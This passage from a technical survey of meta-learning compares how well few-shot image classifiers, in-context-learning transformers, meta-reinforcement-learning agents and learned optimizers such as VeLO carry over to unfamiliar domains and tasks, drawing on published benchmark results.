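Meta-learners can keep their lead when the source of the images changes. Chen and colleagues trained the same methods on Omniglot's handwritten characters, leaving out the Latin alphabet, and tested them on handwritten English letters and digits. With one example per class, the meta-learners scored between 70.4% and 75.6%, compared with 63.9% for the baseline. With five examples, their lead shrank to between 1 and 3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the lead to the baseline's training without data augmentation, which let it overfit the training characters.

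### Crops, satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays

Bird pictures are still ordinary photographs. Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, built a benchmark that moves further away in steps. Its pictures of diseased crops are specialized but otherwise ordinary photographs. Satellite images lack perspective, close-ups of skin lesions also lack natural scenes, and chest X-rays lack color as well. Every method trained a 10-layer network on mini-ImageNet and then faced 600 tasks per setting, with 5, 20 or 50 examples per class. These are the accuracies with five examples, where guessing gives 20%:

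| Test images | Untrained network | MAML | Prototypical networks | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 69.7% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 89.3% |
| Satellite images | 58.0% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| Skin lesions | 37.9% | 40.1% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 21.8% | 23.5% | 24.1% | 26.0% |

The untrained network has random weights, and only a final layer on top of it learns from the examples. Fine-tuning starts from a network pretrained in the ordinary way and adjusts every layer.

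Fine-tuning came first in all four domains. Across all 12 combinations of domain and number of examples, its accuracy averaged 67.2%, compared with 59.8% for prototypical networks, the best of the meta-learners. Guo and colleagues report an average of only 38.8% for MAML, but that counts the four tests with 50 examples per class as zeros because MAML needed too much memory to run them. On the other eight tests, MAML and prototypical networks both averaged 58.1%, 6.4 points below fine-tuning.

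Matching networks averaged 50.2%, below the untrained network's 54.0%. The whole deficit comes from the tests with 50 examples, since the two were level with 5 or 20. On satellite images, the accuracy of matching networks fell from 77.1% with 20 examples to 54.4% with 50. The images were no less familiar with 50 examples, so the method probably handles large sets of examples badly, which would explain the deficit without negative transfer.

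With five examples, prototypical networks achieved 86% of fine-tuning's advantage over guessing on crops and 90% on satellite images, but only about 70% on skin lesions and X-rays. The X-ray figure is imprecise because fine-tuning beat guessing by only a few points there. These percentages are more informative than the gap between meta-learning and fine-tuning, which doesn't widen steadily from crops to X-rays, partly because every method is close to guessing on X-rays.

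Fine-tuning changed the first layer most in every domain, whereas MAML had barely changed the lower layers when it adapted to new tasks within mini-ImageNet. But adjusting all the layers gave no higher average accuracy than adjusting one. Training only a classifier on top of the frozen pretrained network gave 64.2%, adjusting one layer of the network as well gave 67.4%, and adjusting all of them gave 67.2%.

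Guo and colleagues also tried feature-wise transformation, which rescales and shifts a network's features during training to help them generalize to new domains. Earlier work had found that it helped when moving from one kind of natural photograph to another. On this benchmark, it lowered the average accuracy of each of the three meta-learners they combined it with by about 2 to 4 points.

Meta-learning can also prepare a network for fine-tuning. Cai and Shen (2020) tested this approach on the same four domains in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning*. In each training task, they fine-tuned the network's last block of layers on the labeled examples. A second network then classified the remaining images by comparing features, and the outer loop updated both networks to reduce the errors. With five examples per class, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.9 points on crops and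 4.5 on satellite images, but did worse by 8.8 points on skin lesions and 4.8 on X-rays. Cai and Shen suggest that learning to fine-tune on everyday photographs may have made the network less suited to fine-tuning on dissimilar images.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears from those numbers. With 20 examples, meta fine-tuning was ahead on skin lesions too, by 2.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 61.8% on skin lesions with five examples and 60.3% with 20, which is odd, since more data should help. The two systems also differed in ways other than meta-learning. When Cai and Shen used the same comparison network for both, with 20 examples, meta fine-tuning was 0.4 points ahead on satellite images and 0.6 behind on skin lesions, both within the margin of error.

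### Separating distance from difficulty

Accuracy on chest X-rays could be low because they look very different from everyday photographs, or because lung diseases are hard to tell apart given only five examples. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured these two factors separately.

For distance, they used a network trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which mini-ImageNet comes. They averaged its features over each class, then calculated the earth mover's distance (EMD) between ImageNet's class averages and those of the target dataset. If each set of averages is a set of piles of earth, this is the average distance the earth must travel to turn one set into the other. They convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

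$$\text{similarity} = e^{-0.01\,\text{EMD}}.$$

To measure difficulty, they trained a network on a labeled fifth of the target dataset and tested it on few-shot tasks from the rest. Its accuracy estimates what is achievable when the domain doesn't change. The table compares this accuracy with that of a network given ordinary pretraining on ImageNet. Both networks have 18 layers and get five examples per class.

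| Test images | Distance from ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained in the same domain | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 21.9 | 92.8% | 99.5% | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 21.7 | 84.7% | 96.7% | 12.0 |
| Skin lesions | 22.3 | 44.1% | 55.6% | 11.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 22.3 | 25.5% | 39.2% | 13.7 |

By this measure the four domains are almost equally far from ImageNet, yet the pretrained network's accuracy ranges from 25.5% to 92.8%. Most of that range reflects how difficult each domain is. Accuracy on crops and X-rays differs by 67 points after pretraining on ImageNet, and still differs by 60 points when each network is trained in its own domain.

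Guo and colleagues concluded that accuracy on their benchmark depends on similarity to natural photographs, and they ranked crop pictures as the most similar. Oh and colleagues repeated the distance measurement with eight other networks and found every time that crop pictures were further from ImageNet than skin lesion pictures. This weakens the conclusion, because crops are by far the easier of the two to classify.

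The estimate of difficulty is rough because it depends on how much data a fifth of the dataset contains. For CUB, that is about 12 photographs per bird species. A network trained on them scored 64.0%, far below the 83.9% from pretraining on ImageNet, so its score was not an upper limit on accuracy. The estimate is more believable for the four distant domains, where a fifth of the data averages more than 200 images per class.

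Oh and colleagues mainly compared kinds of pretraining, so the shortfalls of 7 to 14 points show how much ordinary transfer loses when the domain changes. Pretraining on pictures from the target domain helped a great deal. In one test, a network that trained itself on about 8,000 unlabeled crop pictures, by learning to match altered copies of the same image, scored 97.5% on crop tasks, compared with 92.8% after pretraining on more than a million labeled ImageNet photographs. On birds and cars, which are closer to ImageNet, pretraining on the labeled photographs worked better.

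### Where the decline was milder

Meta-learning transferred better when the training images were more varied. *Meta-Album* (Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues, 2023) assembled datasets from ten domains, including insects, bacteria, boats, textures and printed characters. Using 30 of these datasets, it compared accuracy on new classes from the training dataset with accuracy on datasets not used in training. Accuracy was lower on the new datasets, but not dramatically so. Prototypical networks generally did best in both settings, though fine-tuning narrowly beat them on new datasets with one example per class. Fine-tuning also generally beat MAML and matching networks. Learning each task from scratch did worst.

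The new datasets differed less from the training data than X-rays differ from photos of everyday objects. For example, a system might train on fungi, among other things, and then be tested on flowers. Ullah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave tests on entirely new domains to future work. As with the thermometers, training on a wider range of tasks lets a system handle more new tasks.

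In this experiment, the meta-learners processed more than six times as many images as the fine-tuning baseline. With five examples per class, they trained on 60,000 tasks of 105 images each, while the baseline trained on 60,000 batches of 16 images. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with objects and birds, the baseline processed several times as many images as the meta-learners. These differences in the amount of training may help explain why prototypical networks lost to fine-tuning there and beat it here.

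Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, removed that difference by training both methods until they stopped improving, as they later did on 21 benchmarks. On new tasks from mini-ImageNet, MAML scored 62.4% and pretraining with a new final layer scored 60.1%, a gap within the margin of error. Each starting point needed a suitable way of adapting, and the pretrained network scored only 25.1% when it was adapted with MAML's five gradient steps instead of a fully trained final layer.

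Miranda and colleagues connect this near tie to how little the benchmark's tasks vary. Their measure is the diversity coefficient, the same average distance between tasks' weight profiles as in the later comparison. The profile of a task $\tau$ is a list $F_\tau$ of how sensitive the reference network's predictions are to each weight, after retraining of its final layer on the task. (Statisticians know the list as the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.) Only the directions of the lists count, so for a benchmark $B$ the coefficient is

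$$\mathrm{div}(B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1, \tau_2}\left[1 - \frac{F_{\tau_1} \cdot F_{\tau_2}}{\lVert F_{\tau_1} \rVert \, \lVert F_{\tau_2} \rVert}\right].$$

It is 0 if all the lists point the same way, and its maximum is 1. Miranda and colleagues used nearly 125,000 pairs of tasks to calculate it for mini-ImageNet and got values between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the reference network.

Diversity within a benchmark is different from distance between domains. In the thermometer example, diversity corresponds to $\tau^2$, the variance among the training rooms, and a change of domain corresponds to $d$, the new room's distance from their average. The near tie on mini-ImageNet was measured on test tasks from the same benchmark. It is good evidence that unequal training had exaggerated MAML's weakness on familiar kinds of picture, but it doesn't establish that MAML would also tie with pretraining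 when the test images are birds or X-rays.

The same limit applies to Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets with about 53 million images. Guo and colleagues point out that it contains only natural images and that its training and test classes come from the same domain. Meta-Dataset was one of the 21 benchmarks in the later comparison by Miranda and colleagues. On it, pretraining led MAML by 0.08 standard deviations when MAML took five steps per task and by 0.04 when it took ten, both very small differences.

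### Large pretrained models

Vision models have since grown far larger than the 10- and 18-layer networks in these experiments. *Florence* (2021) reports an early test of a large general-purpose vision model on Guo and colleagues' four domains. With five examples per class, the model averaged 68.5%, compared with 60.6% for the fine-tuned 10-layer network and 68.0% for the winner of a 2020 competition on the benchmark. The winning system combined several networks and also learned from the unlabeled test images.

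Oh and colleagues estimated the accuracy achievable without a change of domain. Florence fell short of their estimates by about 2 points on crops, 7 on satellite images and 10 on X-rays, and slightly exceeded their estimate on skin lesions. These gaps are approximate because the networks differ, but large-scale pretraining seems to have removed much of the accuracy loss from changing domain except on X-rays, where Florence's score of 29.3% was closer to guessing than to the estimate of 39.2%.

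It is less clear whether meta-training on many small tasks adds anything to a large pretrained model. Ullah and colleagues saw signs that models pretrained on massive datasets could make meta-learning unnecessary for image classification. In a 2021 competition on new classes from familiar datasets, the winning entry used pretrained networks and scored between 92% and 99% on the five final datasets. Further training on the competition's own training data was still important, but that training does not have to be meta-learning.

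Research on small training sets has continued. *Revisiting Continuity of Image Tokens for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2025) still uses mini-ImageNet's 64 training classes and the same four test domains, and *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) uses the same benchmark. In *A Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Method Based on Domain Knowledge Mapping*, Chen, Yin and Yang (2025) add a meta-training stage after pretraining and call efficient fine-tuning of large models from a few examples an open question.

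The comparison between Florence and the competition winner leaves the value of meta-training for large models unsettled, because the two differ in their networks, pretraining data and methods of adaptation. A direct test would adapt one large pretrained model with and without meta-training, using the same data and the same budget.

Oh and colleagues raised their 18-layer network's accuracy on X-rays from 25.5% to 29.6% by training it on ImageNet together with only about 5,000 unlabeled X-rays. The network was then about as accurate as Florence, a much larger model.

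## Do systems that learn from their context cope with new kinds of task?

Moving from everyday objects to X-rays changes the pictures but not the form of the task. With in-context learning, researchers can test changes to the task itself. They can generate artificial tasks from a formula, train a transformer on some of them and control exactly how the new ones differ. In these experiments, transformers have learned methods that work far outside the range of their training tasks, but they have usually failed when a new task needed a method that training never required.

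### Learning a linear function from examples

In the standard setup, a task is a hidden list of coefficients $w$. Each input $x$ is a list of random numbers, and its output is the weighted sum $y = w \cdot x$, sometimes with added noise. The transformer reads several inputs with their outputs, then predicts the output for one more input. Its own weights stay fixed, so it must work out the coefficients from the examples.

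How many different tasks does a transformer need in training before it can do this for new ones? Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks with eight coefficients drawn from a bell curve. They trained transformers on $M$ fixed lists of coefficients, tested them on fresh lists from the same bell curve, and compared the predictions with those of two ideal estimators. One estimator knows the $M$ training lists and assumes that the new task is among them. It averages the lists, giving each a share $p_i$ that depends on how well the list fits the examples:

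$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

The other estimator is ridge regression, which assumes only that the coefficients follow the bell curve:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ lists the outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $\sigma^2 I$ pulls the estimate toward zero, much as the prior in the thermometer example pulled estimates toward 20 degrees.

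Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the estimator that has memorized the training lists, and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression, which is the best method for new tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training brought the transformer closer to the memorizing estimator, as one would expect, because that estimator makes the smallest possible error on the training tasks. Above the threshold, extra training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training loss.

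This threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with eight coefficients to about 65,000 with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks evenly would grow exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the transformers were not simply interpolating between memorized tasks. A smaller network had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it could memorize less.

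The new tasks in this experiment came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. The results show how many tasks a transformer needs to learn a distribution, but not how it performs on tasks from outside that distribution.

### How wide must the training range be?

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this by leaving part of the task space out of training. Each task is a list of ten coefficients whose squares sum to 1, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole. The cap's half-angle is the largest angle between the pole and any training task, so 90 degrees gives half the sphere and 180 degrees gives all of it. They trained 12 transformers, one for each half-angle from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and gave each 50 examples per task.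 The test tasks came from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole.

When the cap's half-angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above that, they did about equally well on the whole sphere. The threshold rose to about 135 degrees when Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25. Both figures are approximate because the half-angles went up in steps of 15 degrees.

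A cap of 120 degrees sounds like two-thirds of the sphere, but in ten dimensions it covers about 94% of the surface. This makes the result look less impressive. However, the tasks left out are a long way from the training tasks. If an estimate of the coefficients is at an angle $\theta$ from the true list, its expected squared error is

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

A test task 175 degrees from the pole is 55 degrees from the edge of a 120-degree cap. Using the closest training task as the estimate would give an error of 0.85, barely better than the 1 from always predicting zero. The transformers' error was far lower, so they must have learned something other than how to find the nearest training task.

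The threshold doesn't seem to depend on the share of the surface covered by the cap either. With three coefficients, a 120-degree cap covers only 75% of the sphere, yet the switch still came at about the same angle. It also came at about that angle in networks with two, three and ten layers.

Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on narrow caps did better with few examples than ordinary least squares, the textbook method that picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the examples. Without noise, ten examples are enough to determine ten coefficients exactly. With fewer, many lists of coefficients fit the examples equally well, and a transformer trained on the right part of the sphere can choose better among them. Like the thermometer prior, this training makes predictions worse outside the familiar region. With many examples, the transformer trained on the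 narrowest cap did worse than least squares even on its own kind of task.

Above the threshold, the transformers performed much like least squares, except that their error never fell to exactly zero after ten examples. So the widely trained transformers have almost no transfer gain over least squares anywhere, although their gain over an untrained transformer, which can't do the task at all, is large. Their performance stays steady across the sphere because they have learned a method that suits every linear function and contains little knowledge about any particular region.

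Goddard and colleagues also compared the transformers with the Bayesian estimator that is optimal for the training distribution. This estimator assigns zero probability to every task outside the cap, so however many examples it sees from such a task, it can at best choose the closest task inside. Transformers trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better than the estimator on the opposite side of the sphere, which was possible only because training had not made them optimal for the training distribution. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on many tasks departed from the memorizing estimator in a similar way.

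For narrow caps, though, the Bayesian estimator is easy to beat. With a 45-degree cap, the closest training task to one at 175 degrees is 130 degrees away, which gives an error of about 3.3, worse than predicting zero every time. The comparison is more meaningful near the threshold, where the estimator's error is still 0.85 and the transformer's is close to zero.

The number of training tasks matters as well as the width of the cap. In a further experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of different widths. Transformers trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only inside it, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere.

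The threshold differed from 120 degrees in other settings. It was about 135 degrees when the outputs were yes-or-no labels instead of numbers. For functions computed by a small neural network, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how Goddard and colleagues sampled the network's weights.

### Functions of an unfamiliar kind

Every test task on the sphere is still a linear function, so one method solves them all. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested functions from different families. They began with two families that a transformer had seen in training. In one, all 20 coefficients were nonzero, and in the other only two were. A transformer trained on an even mixture of both did about as well on each family as a transformer trained on that family alone, so it could select the right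 method from the examples. Transformers trained on only one family did poorly on the other.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a transformer on straight lines and sine waves. It fitted either kind well. Given the sum of a line and a wave, it made reasonable predictions only if one dominated. If both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and did not follow the examples. On the same sums, a transformer trained only on lines at least came close to the best straight line through the points.

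They also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The average training frequency was 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 were so rare that only about 100 of the billion training sequences contained one. The transformer handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on rarer ones. Baxter's guarantee covers only the average error, so it doesn't rule out failures on rare tasks.

Yadlowsky and colleagues demonstrated these failures with plots of predictions for individual functions. The plots clearly show that the transformer hadn't learned to add its two families together. They don't measure transfer decay, because measuring that would require a baseline learner given the same points.

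A mathematical analysis published in 2026 explains why some combinations of familiar tasks are easy. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. For linear functions, its prediction for a new input $x$ is

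$$\hat{y} = x^\top A\, c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

The matrix $A$ comes from training. The vector $c$ summarizes the $n$ examples and approaches the true coefficients $w$ as $n$ grows. If the training tasks vary only in certain directions, training produces an $A$ that keeps the parts of $c$ in those directions and suppresses the rest.

The model therefore keeps all of a new task that combines the training directions, even if no training task combined them that way. The set of all such combinations is called the span. If a task lies at an angle $\theta$ to the span, the model loses the part outside it. When the task's coefficient vector has length 1 and the examples have no noise, the error approaches $\sin^2\theta$ as the number of examples grows. This is 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, the same error as predicting zero. Goddard and colleagues note that transformers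 failed on linear tasks at right angles to all the training tasks when Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested them.

A full-size transformer, however, can fail on tasks that lie within the span of its training tasks. Even a 15-degree cap contains tasks that point slightly in all ten directions, so its span is the whole space, yet Goddard and colleagues' transformer failed outside the cap. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer failed on a line plus a wave, which is also a combination of familiar functions. The simplified network applies one formula to every set of examples, whereas this transformer behaved as though it first chose one family of functions, and neither family fitted the sum.

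Failure is also possible when the rule stays the same and only the inputs change. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyzed a one-layer transformer whose inputs come from a fixed set of $K$ vectors at right angles to one another. Every vector appears among the examples with its output, so the transformer can answer by finding the example that matches the new input and copying its output. The share of attention that goes to matching examples is

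$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + \sum e^{\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ scores the match and each $\beta$ scores one of the other $K-1$ vectors. Training makes $\alpha$ large for the vectors it uses. If the test vectors are at right angles to all of those, every score is zero and the share falls to $1/K$. The transformer then averages all the outputs and does no better than random guessing, although the correct answer is in its input next to an identical vector.

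According to the same analysis, small shifts in the vectors do little harm. Fine-tuning on the new inputs repairs the matching and doesn't always reduce performance on the old ones. The transformer learned a way to match particular vectors, which is narrower than the general rule "find the same input and copy its output."

### Tables and language

If wide training ranges protect against failure, it should help to make artificial training tasks as varied as possible. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues took this approach with TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data that they introduced in 2022. They trained it on synthetic tables produced by randomly generated cause-and-effect rules. Given a real table's labeled rows as examples, it predicts the missing labels. It has competed well with carefully tuned conventional methods on small tables. Its training data included no real tables, but the developers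 designed the table generator to imitate the relationships they expected in real ones. Its success on real tables is therefore evidence that the generator was broad enough, but doesn't establish that TabPFN can handle relationships the generator would never produce.

For language models, it is much harder to say which tasks are new. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody quite knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks, or how far the tasks in a prompt are from those in the text. Researchers can at least control what a model sees in an additional stage of meta-training. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided BIG-Bench, a large collection of language and reasoning tasks, into tasks inside and outside the distribution used for this extra training.

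Their method, called CoDI, separates finding a rule from applying it. One language model sees a few solved examples, but not the new question, and writes a rule, a procedure and a note on when the rule applies. A second model, whose weights never change, uses these instructions to answer the question. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, trains the first model to write instructions that lead to more correct answers. The table compares CoDI with the same language model before the extra training, when it answers directly from the examples.

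| Language model | Inside the distribution: before | With CoDI | Gain (points) | Outside: before | With CoDI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 64.7% | +35.3 | 53.3% | 63.0% | +9.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.0% | 43.0% | +17.0 | 45.0% | 55.7% | +10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 23.0% | +3.0 | 44.3% | 48.3% | +4.0 |

The gain from CoDI fell sharply outside the distribution for Qwen and less so for Gemma. Llama's gain was small both inside and outside the distribution. The tasks outside were easier, which left less room for improvement, but this doesn't account for all of the drop in Qwen's gain, since CoDI removed half of Qwen's errors inside the distribution and about a fifth of its errors outside.

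CoDI also uses more computation on each question, because the model must first write out instructions. When the trained Qwen model answered directly from examples, it gained 12 points inside the distribution and only 2 outside, so most of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks came from writing down a rule. The model had to learn to do this well. Without the extra training, asking Qwen to write a strategy first lowered its score outside the distribution from 53.3% to 38.3%.

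MetaICL, another form of meta-training, caused clear negative transfer. It trains a language model across many tasks to produce answers directly from examples. With the same amount of computation as CoDI, it raised Qwen's score on tasks inside the training distribution by less than 3 points and lowered its score on tasks outside it from 53.3% to 28.7%. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems dropped even more, from 63.1% to 16.8%. This large drop suggests that extra training on a narrow set of tasks damaged abilities the model had already learned from text, such as working through a problem in steps.

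Separating the two jobs, as CoDI does, seems to help prevent such damage. A version that trained one model to do everything at once scored 40.3% outside the distribution, also below the untrained model's score.

Meta-training can help more than using a larger model. With the second model fixed, instructions from the trained 4-billion-parameter model led to about 62% accuracy on tasks outside the training distribution, compared with 57% for instructions from a model eight times its size without that training. But two much stronger general models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, scored 84.0% and 73.7% on the same tasks without CoDI's training. Their developers don't publish their training data, and BIG-Bench has been public for years, so these scores are weak evidence about new kinds of task.

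### Agents that adapt as they act

A reinforcement learning agent has to gather its own examples. It acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. In meta-reinforcement learning, it trains on many related tasks and learns to use this experience to work out which task it is facing. Some agents keep the experience in a memory that influences their next actions, so they can adapt within a single episode while their weights stay fixed. (Systems that learn a new reinforcement learning rule raise separate questions, since they do change weights.)

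DeepMind applied this idea on a large scale in its Adaptive Agent (2023), which it trained on an enormous variety of automatically generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent had several tries at each task and kept its memory between them, so it could explore on an early try and use what it found on a later one. Hoppmann and Scholz identify two techniques that helped the method scale. An automated curriculum selects training tasks to suit the agent's current ability, and distillation passes what one trained network has learned to another.

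DeepMind tested the agent on held-out tasks from the same generator and on tasks that people had designed in the same simulated world. On many of these, the agent improved over a handful of tries, at a speed DeepMind compared with that of human players. The particular combinations of objects, rules and goals were new to the agent, but the objects, controls and basic forms of rule were familiar. The result is therefore closer to success within a very broad distribution than to success on a new kind of task.

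In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026) distinguish new tasks that fall between the training tasks from ones that lie beyond them. They trained simulated robots on recorded experience from 20 tasks at a time. Their method compresses recent experience into a short description of the task, and learns descriptions that help predict what will happen several steps ahead. At test time, the robot starts with a blank description and updates it at every step.

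In some experiments, Nakhaei and colleagues left gaps in the training range. A two-legged running robot called the cheetah trained at target speeds of 0 to 2 and 6 to 10, forward and backward, and was then tested at speeds of 2 to 6. In other experiments, they tested robots outside the training range. For example, the cheetah trained at speeds of 3 to 8 with varying body lengths, and the new tasks included speeds of 1, 2, 9 and 10 and bodies shorter or longer than any in training. The table gives the average total reward without any practice episodes.

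| Robot and what varies | Where the new tasks lie | Reward inside the training range | Reward outside it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | In the gaps | 706 | 756 | +7% |
| Finger, speed | In the gaps | 943 | 948 | +1% |
| Walker, speed | In the gaps | 786 | 773 | −2% |
| Cheetah, length and speed | Beyond the ends | 935 | 866 | −7% |
| Finger, length and speed | Beyond the ends | 972 | 887 | −9% |
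| Walker, length and speed | Beyond the ends | 937 | 788 | −16% |
| Walker, friction | Beyond the ends | 578 | 474 | −18% |
| Hopper, mass | Beyond the ends | 566 | 583 | +3% |

Performance in the gaps stayed close to performance inside the training range. Beyond the ends it usually fell, although the one-legged hopper did just as well with masses outside its training range. The table omits a ninth experiment, in which a four-legged robot had to run in a given direction. Its reward fell by 46% on angles outside the training range. But that range already covered the full circle, so the new angles, which were more than half a turn, pointed the same way as angles inside it.

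These changes in reward also depend on how hard each task is. On the walker with unusual friction, all five competing methods earned rewards between about 435 and 485, so part of the decline may come from harder tasks. Nakhaei and colleagues' lead over FOCAL, an earlier method that learns descriptions only by telling tasks apart, is more informative. Beyond the training range, that lead fell from 56 points to almost nothing for friction, but grew from 38 points to 130 for the walker with varying length and speed. Both methods use meta-learning, so neither comparison measures the transfer gain over a robot that learns each task from scratch.

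The largest declines came with entirely new activities. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. After training on ten activities, Nakhaei and colleagues' method succeeded 83.5% of the time on those and 15.0% on five new ones. No competing method exceeded 6% on the new activities. After training on 45 activities, the method succeeded 58.7% of the time on those and 24.0% on five new ones. The lower success on familiar activities and higher success on new ones resemble the tradeoff of a broader prior. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests used different new activities and the margins of error for the success rates on them overlap.

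## How far do learned optimizers and learned reinforcement learning rules carry?

Unlike an in-context learner, which changes no weights, a learned optimizer updates the weights of another network, usually one that starts from random values. Only a way of learning carries over, so a learned optimizer might work on tasks that share no content with its training tasks. Learned optimizers from 2026 do work on language models about a million times larger than the networks in their meta-training. But they are only slightly better than the best hand-designed optimizer, and at the largest size they did worse.

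### Training an optimizer

Most networks are trained with Adam, a hand-designed optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, so that weights with small gradients still move. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

A learned optimizer takes similar averages as inputs and learns how to combine them. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe a design that several recent systems share. For each weight, a tiny network receives 39 numbers, including the weight's value, its gradient, running averages over three time spans and measures of how far training has progressed. It returns a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which give the change to the weight:

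$$\Delta\theta = -0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\,m}.$$

The tiny network has only 197 parameters, and the same copy handles every weight, so it can train a model of any size.

The inner loop is a training run. It starts with a task and a network with random weights $\theta_0$, which the optimizer updates $T$ times. Researchers call this an unroll. The outer loop looks for optimizer weights $\phi$ that minimize the meta-objective, which is usually the average loss over the whole run:

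$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t)\right].$$

Some designers use only the final loss, which allows the loss to rise for a while in the middle of a run.

Calculating the gradient of $J$ through thousands of successive updates gives very noisy results, so most designers estimate it by trial. They add random changes $\epsilon_i$, with variance $\sigma^2$, to the optimizer's weights and measure $J$ for each of the $n$ altered versions:

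$$\text{gradient of } J \approx \frac{\epsilon_1 J(\phi+\epsilon_1) + \dots + \epsilon_n J(\phi+\epsilon_n)}{n\sigma^2}.$$

Changes that raise the loss get the most weight in this sum, and the outer loop moves $\phi$ in the opposite direction. Waiting for each run to finish is slow, so many systems make an estimate about every 50 steps and then continue the same run.

A learned optimizer may be applied to a training run that differs from those in meta-training in task, model size or length. Changing from images to language alters what the network has to learn. A larger model can have gradients of a very different size. In a longer run, small errors in the updates accumulate and can take the network into states absent from meta-training. An optimizer may handle one of these changes and fail on another, so a test that varies all of them at once is hard to interpret.

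### VeLO: very broad meta-training

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to train an optimizer that would work on almost any task. They generated training tasks by randomly combining types of network, datasets, loss functions and sizes. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), which Moudgil and colleagues estimate is roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

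On 83 small test tasks that resembled the training tasks, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with the best of about 15 learning rates. On half of them, Adam needed more than 40,000 steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. With one run per task, VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of a more flexible version of Adam on over 85% of the tasks. These comparisons count steps and use training loss. VeLO needs about twice as much memory as Adam and some extra computation.

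VeLO handled several kinds of task that were not in its meta-training. For example, it matched or beat tuned optimizers on networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs and on networks that locate objects in pictures. It did badly on reinforcement learning. With one standard method, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned to walk but earned far less reward than with Adam at its default settings, and with another method it learned only to stand still.

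VeLO also did worse on larger models. It fell behind the baselines at around 500 million parameters, and few of its training tasks used models even 5% that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer after the same number of steps, even though it processed four times as much data in each step.

The effect of run length is clearest in a network that predicts the energies of crystals. VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000. But when VeLO ran for 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than that baseline, and its loss also increased. The task and the model were the same, so length alone turned a large transfer gain into negative transfer. VeLO was meta-trained on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then given some further training on runs of up to 200,000.

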